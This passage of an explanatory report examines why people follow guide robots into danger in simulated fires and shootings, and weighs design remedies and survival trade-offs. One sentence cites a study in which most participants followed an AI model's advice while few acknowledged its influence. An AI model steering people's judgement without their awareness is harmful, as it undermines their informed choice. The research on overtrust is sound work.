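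It is hard to make a robot more likable without also making it seem more intelligent, because remembering a name can do both. The researchers could run a small trial first and adjust the conversation until only the likability ratings changed. They could also test a robot that was rude but obviously capable. If students left it near the first exit but still rated it as intelligent, that would be good evidence that others had stayed with the robot because they liked it.

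## How danger changes whom people follow

The UC Merced researchers think the danger itself made people more likely to follow the robot, though a likable robot or a forgivable mistake could lead someone astray even on an ordinary tour. According to Hong, the researchers' explanation is that stress narrows what people see and consider and makes them want to lean on others, so they may stay with a robot they see as a companion.

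Each part of this explanation could be wrong on its own. A frightened student might still see every exit, might want company but prefer the other students, or might not think of the robot as company.

### Whether fear hides the exits

The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that people use fewer of the cues around them as they become more aroused. Some narrowing helps, because people ignore irrelevant cues first, but with enough fear they miss useful ones too. Someone facing a fire could easily miss a door at the edge of their view.

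In 1987 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched slides of a customer at a restaurant counter. The customer pointed a gun at the cashier in one version and handed over a cheque in the other. Viewers looked at the gun more often and for longer than at the cheque, and those who saw the gun remembered the customer less well. Nobody watching was in danger, though, so the oddness of a gun in a restaurant may explain these results as much as fear does.

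If fear alone made people miss the exits, some students in the powered-down group should have gone the wrong way too. They faced the same emergency, yet all of them escaped or hid. The shooting is a weak test of this, because in the 2023 version a student could hide behind a whiteboard without looking for an exit. Hiding was much less useful in the fire.

The idea is more plausible if people's attention narrows to the robot. A machine that moves, talks and has just called you is hard to ignore, and many people in the Georgia Tech fire missed an exit sign because they were watching the robot. A student could then follow it past a door without comparing the two options.

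People may also see a door and not consider it. Wagner and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Gary Klein and others, which found that experienced fire commanders seldom weighed options. They recognised the kind of fire and took the first course of action that looked workable. This serves commanders well because they have years of experience with fires. A student has no such experience, and the first plan that looks workable may be to follow whoever offers to lead.

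### Whom frightened people want to be with

Stanley Schachter's experiments in the 1950s are the classic evidence that fear makes people want company. He told some students they were about to get painful electric shocks and others that the shocks would be mild. In the first group, 63% wanted to wait with other people, compared with 33% in the second. In a follow-up, frightened students wanted to wait with others expecting shocks, but not with students who were there for another reason.

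That follow-up makes it less obvious that a robot would be suitable company. A fire can destroy a robot, but the robot isn't afraid of it. If frightened people want company that shares their trouble, a student would have to feel that the robot was in danger too, or at least on their side.

People in real fires also tend to move towards familiar people and places. Jonathan Sime reported this in 1985 after studying the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, where about 50 people died. Visitors often headed for the entrance they had come in by, while staff were more likely to use a fire exit.

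The robot was probably the most familiar figure in the building to students in the simulation, because they had spent most of the session with it and everybody else was a stranger. But a preference for the familiar should also draw people to doors they know, and in both the Georgia Tech fire and the 2023 fire-alarm experiment, people followed robots instead.

It is harder to explain why students didn't follow the simulated bystanders. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. In the 2023 version of the UC Merced experiment, several bystanders ran out through nearby exits in view of the participant. A student who simply wanted to be with people should have gone with them. The robot stayed and spoke directly to the student, while the bystanders may have seemed like scenery or left too quickly.

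Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to follow a robot that stays with them. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes an online experiment that compared two kinds of guidance. In one, a single robot led the person to the exit. In the other, robots stood at the junctions and each pointed the person on to the next. Significantly more people followed the robot that went with them. This is consistent with a wish for company, but a moving guide is also easier to follow than a series of pointing arms.

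People might also see a robot as a companion more readily inside a headset. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared how people talked about robots they had worked with in a real room and in a virtual one. People in the real room often described the robots as limited tools, while those in the virtual room talked about the robot more as a collaborator, and one called it "an assistant to help me accomplish my task". If that difference holds in an emergency, the UC Merced study may overstate how readily people would treat a real robot as a companion. However, one person in the real room said they mostly trusted the robots because they were physically there.

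### Delay, and the need for someone to start things

The simulated emergencies were hard to mistake, and everyone in the powered-down group reacted at once. Real emergencies are often less clear. Wagner writes that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began.

Other people can prolong the delay. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when they were with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore the smoke. A calm companion can evidently make a warning seem less serious, and a robot that tells people to stay where they are might have the same effect.

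Wagner describes people in emergencies as confused and "pliable", and says they react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. He thinks that information and leadership, even from a robot, may help get an evacuation started. This readiness to follow could save lives when nobody has begun to leave a building, but it could also get people killed if the robot is wrong.

### Obedience and responsibility

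People might also follow the robot just because it tells them to, even if they don't want company. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, announcements over the public address system told evacuees to return to their desks. Some people in the south tower turned back before the second plane struck it. They had only a loudspeaker to follow, so an instruction that sounds official can evidently be enough to make people comply.

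Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) quotes the Georgia Tech researchers' suggestion that their robot had become an "authority figure", which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. The robot's lit sign would have added to its authority. The UC Merced robot was introduced as a tour guide, so it had less claim to authority in a fire and none of its own in a shooting.

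*The robot made me do it* (2020) separated the effect of a robot's instructions from the effect of its presence. Students played a game in which they earned money by pumping up a balloon but risked bursting it. Some played alone, some beside a silent humanoid robot called Pepper, and some with a Pepper that gave instructions and asked things like "why did you stop pumping?" According to Assembly's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, the silent robot made no significant difference, but students with the talking one took more risks. After a balloon burst, students in the control condition became more careful, while those the robot was encouraging carried on as before.

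That last result closely resembles following a robot that has already got lost. But the students risked only a little money, and those the robot encouraged earned more overall, so its advice was rather good. The experiment shows that a robot's company had little effect on calm people. The UC Merced explanation is about frightened people, so it could still be right.

Handing over responsibility is a slightly different idea. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants believed were real. In the best-known version, 65% went to the highest voltage, but only about a fifth did when the experimenter gave the orders by telephone. Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes, and so stop feeling responsible for the result.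 Colin Holbrook has a similar interest in people who feel that the robot is "in charge".

The comparison with Milgram's experiments has a weakness. His participants thought they were hurting somebody else, so they had reason to want the blame to fall on the experimenter. Shifting the blame would not protect a student who follows a robot into a fire, but handing the decision to the robot may be a relief if the student is frightened and has no plan.

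### The guess that the robot knows something

A student might also follow the robot because they think it has information they lack. Gizmodo Australia defended the Georgia Tech volunteers by saying they may have thought the robot was programmed to send them to the best exit. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) also raises the possibility that people assume a robot has knowledge.

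The assumption has some basis. *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026), from NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, describes a model that can identify safe routes through a single-storey floor plan during a fire. The NIST team is working on a version for several floors. Wagner expects designers would normally give an evacuation robot a map of the building and its exits. He also warns that such a robot could lead people to an exit that building work has removed.

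Alan Wagner told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. The UC Merced robot had just made two mistakes, so the people who followed it would have had to believe something more limited, such as that it was bad at giving tours but was connected to the fire alarms.

In the 2023 version, the cover story gave students little reason to think the robot knew the building, because it presented the robot as another visitor. But the robot was also giving the tour, which suggests some knowledge of the building, and few people would think back to the cover story while someone was shooting.

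### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true of different students, or of the same student at different moments. They do predict different behaviour along the way:

| Why the student follows | Where they look | Which way they go | Pace | What they say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear narrows attention | At the robot or the danger, seldom at exits | Past exits that are easy to miss, but out through an obvious one | Fast, with no pause at doors | They don't remember the exits |
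| They want company | Back and forth between the robot and other people | With whoever feels most familiar | The robot's pace, waiting when it stops | They felt safer with it |
| They obey an instruction | At exits too, then at the robot when it speaks | Wherever it tells them, changing course on command | Hesitant, then moving when told | They did as it asked, perhaps with doubts |
| They hand over responsibility | Around very little, since someone else is deciding | Wherever the robot goes, even if it says nothing | Steady | The robot was in charge |
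| They think it knows more | At exits, smoke and the robot, comparing them | With the robot until the evidence against it is too strong | Slower where there is a choice | They thought the nearer exit was blocked |

The reported UC Merced results test only a few of these explanations. More students followed the humanoid robot, and students who liked robots were more likely to follow one, as the companionship explanation predicts. But a humanlike robot may also seem more authoritative or better informed. Every student with a working robot heard it ask them to follow, so the results can't separate obedience from the other explanations.

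Students' later explanations of their choices would need to be treated with caution. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which 86% of participants followed the advice of the AI model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. A student could similarly explain walking past an exit with a sensible reason that wasn't the real one. Eye movements would be better evidence, because the headset records them before the student has anything to justify.

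### What the headset and controllers can record

The measures Holbrook and colleagues planned in 2023, including gaze, distance, pupil size and grip strength, could test much of this. 홍 gives no results for any of them, and the 2023 paper reports no figures, so it is unclear whether the team analysed them for the 2026 study or based its claim about narrowed attention on earlier research.

One of the planned measures is entropy, which describes how spread out a person's gaze is. If *pᵢ* is the share of time someone spends looking at region *i* of the scene, the entropy is

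*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Suppose the scene has eight regions. If someone looks at each for an equal share of the time, their gaze has an entropy of 3 bits. If they spend 86% of the time looking at the robot and 2% on each other region, the entropy is about 1 bit. Low entropy during the emergency would suggest narrowed attention but wouldn't prove fear, because people who calmly follow a guide also look mostly at its back. The tour provides a baseline, since the same student followed the same robot when nothing was wrong.

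The team also planned to calculate such measures over short, overlapping stretches of time, which could show when attention narrowed. Fear would be the likely cause if a student's gaze narrowed at the first gunshot, but if it stayed wide until the robot called, the call was probably the cause. Students in the powered-down group heard the shots but got no call, so they should show only the narrowing at the first gunshot.

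*Modeling affective and autonomic user states in immersive de-escalation training* (Mavridou et al., 2026) gives some reason to think that bodily measures of arousal work in virtual reality. Eleven Canadian police officers met a simulated person showing symptoms of early psychosis. Their heart rates were significantly higher than at rest, and their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, generally increased too. Eleven people are enough to show that a headset can produce a measurable reaction, but too few to show much about how arousal affects decisions.

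Measuring arousal alone wouldn't be enough to tell the explanations apart either. If fear narrows attention, more frightened students should look at the exits less, and students who look at the exits less should follow more. If frightened students followed more often but looked at the exits just as much, obedience or a wish for company would be a better explanation. UC Merced says the laboratory is also adding brain-interface technology to detect mental load as it happens, which could help distinguish students who are struggling to think from those who have left the thinking to the robot.

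Total evacuation time is much less informative. Wagner and colleagues predicted that people would take longer to get out when a robot led them away from nearby exits. This is almost certainly true because the route is longer, and every explanation in the table predicts it.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Testing the claim that danger makes people follow requires a comparison group in no danger. The same robot could make the same errors and then lead these students past a nearby exit to a distant one. A small payment for leaving quickly would give them a reason to refuse. If about as many followed as in the fire, stress would not be needed to explain the result. That is quite possible, since people in the drone-strike study often deferred to a robot while sitting safely in a chair. To detect a drop from 59% to 44%, the researchers would need about 170 students in each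 group.

The existing experiments don't show that following increases with danger. If anything, they suggest the opposite, since about 95% of people followed a physical robot in the 2023 fire-alarm experiment, compared with 59% at UC Merced. The two experiments differed in many ways, but an especially important difference is that the danger at UC Merced was in the direction the robot was going, so it frightened students and was also evidence that the robot was wrong. Researchers could separate these effects by putting the fire behind students in one group and ahead of them in another. Both groups would be frightened, but only the second would see that the robot was leading them towards the flames.

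A loudspeaker group would help to test the wish for company as well as demand characteristics. If students obeyed the voice as often as the robot, companionship would explain very little. If they mostly ignored it, obedience to a confident instruction couldn't be the main reason they followed the robot, although Milgram's telephone result suggests that people are also less likely to obey when the person giving the instruction isn't in the room. A robot that set off towards the danger without speaking would help to separate the two explanations, because it would draw students who wanted company but not those waiting for orders.

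A comparison with human guides would be most useful if it included both a fellow visitor who got lost twice on the tour and a member of the building's staff who made the same mistakes. Students who mainly want company should follow both. Students who think the guide knows something should follow the staff member much more often. Comparing how often students follow the robot with how often they follow each human would show which guide the robot more closely resembles.

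## What could keep people from following a robot that is wrong

Not using guide robots would be the surest way to keep people from following a mistaken one. Engineers want them anyway, because people often evacuate poorly on their own. Many stay put when a fire alarm sounds, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and some pass a nearby exit to reach the entrance they know.

Most exit signs and floor lights point the same way wherever the fire is. Wagner argues that a robot could react to the emergency as it develops. It could steer people away from a crowded exit, urge people still at their desks to leave, and show firefighters its camera feed before they go in. It might not need many followers to be useful. Wagner cites an experiment by Boukas and others in which a robot sped up a simulated evacuation although only about 12% of people followed it. If that is typical, designers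 have less reason to make a robot as persuasive as they can.

### A guide on a space station and a robot that obstructs a gunman

*Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* (Sheeran and Wagner, 2023) describes a test of a guide robot in a place that few people know their way around. Nine volunteers in headsets toured a virtual International Space Station with an Astrobee, a small cube-shaped robot that flies through the cabin. The robot took a wrong turn into an airlock, said it had made a mistake and turned back. Later it pointed out the airlock as the safest place to be in an emergency.

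Then a fire broke out. The main lights failed, and emergency lights marked the way to the airlock the volunteers already knew. The Astrobee told them to follow it through the fire to a different airlock, and all nine did.

Sheeran and Wagner treat this as a good result, since they had predicted that people would follow the robot and the volunteers rated it a competent guide. The UC Merced team would call much the same behaviour overtrust. Researchers who want a useful guide and those who worry about a dangerous one often both measure how many people follow the robot, but they can't use that number to determine which kind of robot they have.

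The number is also rough, because a result of nine out of nine is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The volunteers weren't very frightened either. Their average fear rose from 2.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. Some may have stayed with the robot because they were confused, since six of them didn't know which hatch they were closing when it told them to seal off the fire.

A robot can also help without anyone following it. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), 150 men from a university played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the scene of a mass shooting in 1999. They had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as they could. On each floor, a robot either raced to where a model predicted the shooter would be five seconds later, or followed five metres behind. Some robots had flashing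 lights and a siren, and some added puffs of smoke.

| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Gets in the way, no lights or smoke | 32.1 |
| Gets in the way, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Keeps its distance, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Gets in the way, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most disruptive robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6%. Most of the effect came from smoke, because lights and a siren made no significant difference without it. The figures for no robot came from an earlier study, so comparisons with them are weaker than those between robots. The simulated robots also had perfect sensors, and McClurg still wants to find out whether the smoke would slow down people trying to escape.

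This robot could protect the simulated pupils whether or not they trusted it. Real pupils might still rely on it too much. McClurg warns that a robot could lead students to believe wrongly that they can escape, and a student who left a good hiding place for that reason would be worse off.

### How close guide robots are to real use

Astrobees fly inside the real space station (Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues, 2026, *Astrobee*), but leading an evacuation is only a proposed use for them. On Earth, guide robots are also mostly at the research stage. In 2021 Wagner rated several kinds on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in use. A robot that drives to a fixed spot and points people towards an exit scored 5 to 6. A robot that leads people all the way, like the one in the UC Merced study, scored 3, and Wagner knew of none outside simulations.

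In 2026, the obstacles to using robots as guides are legal as well as technical. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) write in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* that liability and problems of trust largely keep robots out of guiding roles. Emergency services are more interested in robots as scouts. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security had first responders assess a four-legged robot in Texas. They steer it remotely into a hazardous area and look through its cameras, so members of the public don't have to decide whether to follow it.

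Designers still have time to test remedies before many people meet a guide robot in a fire. The UC Merced experiment in effect tested two in a simulated emergency: a less humanlike body and a robot that switches itself off. Robots that state their uncertainty, exits that stand out more than the robot, and training people to check the robot's advice are still proposals, though other experiments give some idea of how well they might work.

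### A less humanlike robot

In UC Merced's profile of the laboratory, Colin Holbrook advises designers to avoid making robots too humanlike in some contexts. Faces, voices and gestures that help people feel a connection with a robot may also lead them to follow it into danger. The UC Merced result supports this advice if the humanoid robot's shape was the reason more people followed it.

Giving a robot a plainer body is clearly not enough to keep people from following it. Nearly half the students followed the less humanlike robot, all nine volunteers followed a flying cube, and everyone in the main Georgia Tech test followed a machine on wheels. A plainer body may also have a drawback. In the Pepper experiment by Ayaz and colleagues, people grew warier of the expressive robot when it made errors, although nobody in that experiment was in danger.

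Some humanlike features are also useful. Wagner's group showed people simulations of six robot designs and asked what each robot was telling them to do. They best understood one with arms that gestured and a display that could change. A designer could keep the arms and leave out the face, but whether that would keep people from following a mistaken robot depends on which feature the UC Merced students responded to.

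One of Wagner's own design principles, however, is that an evacuation robot should act as an authority figure, since people may not comply otherwise. Authority would help when the robot is right and someone refuses to leave their desk, but it would presumably be just as effective at getting people to follow a robot that is wrong.

### A robot that states its limits

Warning people in advance has not worked well. Most people in UC Merced's drone-strike study deferred to the robot despite a warning, and some of the Georgia Tech volunteers followed a robot they had been told was broken.

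In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a researcher also warned participants that a robot was still learning to solve pattern puzzles and might make mistakes. Participants had to wait for the robot's answer to each puzzle before giving their own. The paper concludes that people will trust a robot that pays attention to them even if it is wrong.

A general warning that robots can make mistakes is hard to use. Almost everyone knows this already, but someone in a smoky corridor needs to know whether the robot is making a mistake now.

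Modest claims about a robot might even make people rely on it more. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a video game in which people sorted casualties by urgency while a robot gave hints. Those who thought a human was operating the robot learned the most and gave it credit for their success. Those who thought it was an independent AI collaborator were more likely to blame it for failures. Hansol Rheem, who led the research, thinks people expect too much of an autonomous robot and stop listening when it disappoints them. If so, people who expected less of a robot would be more likely to keep trusting it after an error, which is good only if its next advice is sound.

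A specific statement from the robot when people are deciding where to go looks more promising. The robot could say, "I can't tell whether this corridor is clear. If you can see an exit, use it." This would tell people what to do instead, and it would come when the Georgia Tech volunteers were most responsive to signs that the robot was wrong. In 2016, the Georgia Tech team listed how robots might indicate how much trust they deserve as a question for future research. None of the emergency experiments has tried a message like this with a robot that leads people towards danger.

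The robot's confidence would also have to be calibrated, meaning that it matches the robot's success rate. For example, about 80% of the routes it rates as 80% likely to be safe should be safe. A robot with an out-of-date map could give a high rating to a route through a door that builders have bricked up. People who had heard the robot report low confidence before might then be especially likely to believe it.

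### A robot that switches itself off

Switching the robot off had by far the largest effect in the UC Merced study, since according to 홍 nobody in the powered-down group went towards the danger. But the researchers had decided in advance when that robot would switch off, whereas a real one would have to detect for itself that it couldn't help. *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated guide robot that can do a small part of this. Its designers set requirements, such as reaching the exit within a time limit and avoiding collisions, and its controller repeatedly calculates a movement that satisfies all of them. If it finds none, the robot stops and records why, then starts again if the problem goes away.

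This method works when a person runs off and the robot can't keep up. It wouldn't stop the robot from leading people into a fire unless someone had written a requirement about fire and fitted a sensor that could check it. The most dangerous failures are the ones the robot doesn't detect, and it can't switch itself off in response to those.

A robot that stops can also get in the way. Zhou and colleagues had 56 people escape along a virtual hotel corridor, 2.2 metres wide, that contained four robots. The robots pulled aside, moved along the walls towards the exit, froze in place or drove down the middle. People ranked pulling aside best, with an average rank of 1.3 out of 4. Freezing, the usual default in the industry, averaged 2.9. The experiment measured people's preferences more than their safety, and these robots gave no directions, but a robot that has to stop guiding people should probably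 move to the side first.

The robot should also say clearly that it is giving up, as the UC Merced robot did in the 2023 version. Two of the Georgia Tech volunteers stood beside their robot in the later tests, and a guide that fell silent without explanation might leave more people waiting for it to start again.

### Exits that stand out more than the robot

Flashing lights around the door might have helped the Georgia Tech volunteers who missed an exit sign because they were watching the robot. The robot could also dim its own lights near exits or point them out as it passes.

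The best evidence that a visible alternative helps comes from Wagner's online comparison of a robot that leads people with robots that point the way. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction, and some had earlier watched the robot make a mistake. The table shows how many followed:

| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leads the whole way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
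| One robot leads the whole way, earlier mistake | 60% | Under 12% |
| Robots point the way in turn, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point the way in turn, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When one robot led the whole way, its mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by at least 33 with one. People seem to have acted on their doubts mainly when they could see an alternative. This would explain why a more conspicuous exit could make people warier of a bad guide without making them much warier of a good one heading for that exit.

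A crowd is more persuasive than a sign, though, and these people were looking at a screen. The space-station volunteers had emergency lights leading to an exit that the robot itself had recommended, and all nine went the other way. The lights were evidently not enough, but the experiment can't show whether they had any effect, because every group had them.

Making an exit conspicuous is also dangerous if there is fire behind it. The building would need a system that could detect which exits were safe and light only those. That system would have most of the information a guide robot needs, so the robot might be unnecessary.

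### Teaching people to check

People could learn a short emergency routine of looking for an exit before following anyone, and no longer following a guide that heads towards smoke or shots. The aim would be for people to think first of the nearest safe door, so that they don't have to judge the robot's reliability while frightened.

No experiment has tested this routine, but Hu and colleagues found that practice changes what people need from a robot. Twenty people had three minutes to get out of a smoke-filled virtual school. They had a reason to linger because they earned money for picking up objects on the way, but they lost all of it if they were late. One robot kept pulling them towards the exit, and another waited until they were ready. The pulling robot worked better on the first attempt but had no advantage by the second, when people knew the task.

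Both robots led people the right way, so the participants learned about evacuating but not about catching a guide's mistakes. Watching a robot fail isn't enough training either, because the UC Merced students saw one fail on their tour and that didn't protect enough of them. A useful drill would probably use a robot that is right in some rounds and wrong in others, so that people practise both following it and refusing it under pressure.

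Rheem's team is now testing ways to help emergency responders, who train regularly, gradually develop the right level of trust in an AI teammate. Because hotel guests and shoppers don't get regular training, a building would have to rely on trained staff who could overrule the robot for them.

### Why less trust is not always safer

All of these remedies could backfire by making people ignore a robot that is right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of people survive a fire if they find their own way out, 98% if they follow a robot that is right, and 60% if they follow one that is wrong.

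Let *p* be the probability that the robot is right. Someone who follows it has a survival chance of 0.98*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*). This is better than 0.90 only if

*p* > (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (0.98 − 0.60) ≈ 0.79.

People therefore do better by following the robot when it is right more than about 79% of the time. The threshold is high because following a wrong robot loses them 30 percentage points, while following a right one gains them only 8.

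| Robot is right | Everyone follows | Nobody follows | People follow only when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 79.0% survive | 90% survive | 94.0% survive |
| 79% of the time | 90.0% | 90% | 96.3% |
| 95% of the time | 96.1% | 90% | 97.6% |
| 99% of the time | 97.6% | 90% | 97.9% |

A campaign that persuaded everyone to ignore the robot would save 110 people in every 1,000 if the robot is right half the time, but would lead to 61 more deaths if it is right 95% of the time. The last column always has the best outcome, so the aim should be to match people's trust to the robot's reliability, and if possible to its reliability on the route in front of them.

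Holbrook's advice looks less safe under the same numbers. Suppose a plainer body lowers the rate of following by 20 percentage points, as it seems to have done at UC Merced, and that the drop is the same whether the robot is right or wrong. Of 1,000 people in a fire, 200 fewer would follow. That would save 60 lives if the robot was wrong and cause 16 more deaths if it was right. Over 20 such fires, with the robot right in 19, the plainer body would save 60 lives and cause 304 more deaths.

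Nobody knows whether a plainer body would reduce following equally when the robot is right and when it is wrong, because none of the students had a robot that led them to safety. Tests of any remedy need a group that does. A remedy that reduces following by 20 points when the robot is wrong and by 2 when it is right would be very valuable. One that reduces it by 20 in both cases would be worth using only with a fairly unreliable robot.

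The break-even point also depends on the building. If only 70% of people would survive alone, perhaps because of thick smoke, following a robot improves their chances as long as it is right more than about 26% of the time. In the UC Merced simulation, everyone whose robot switched off reached safety, so even a perfect guide couldn't have improved their chances. Students who could see a door had good reason to be much more suspicious of the robot than a guest on the thirtieth floor of a dark hotel would have.

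Wagner would set a stricter standard than the break-even point. His first design principle is "Do no harm," meaning that it is better to have no evacuation robots than ones that may increase the risk to the people they guide. Taken literally, this would rule out the robot in the example that is right 95% of the time, because in one fire out of twenty it would cut its followers' survival from 90% to 60%, even though it would save many more people than it killed. The argument for being so strict is that nobody could be sure of the 95%, because a guide robot might work in a building for years without facing a serious fire. Wagner therefore wants developers to show that a robot is safe before they install it, and expects it to need testing every year afterwards, like other emergency equipment.
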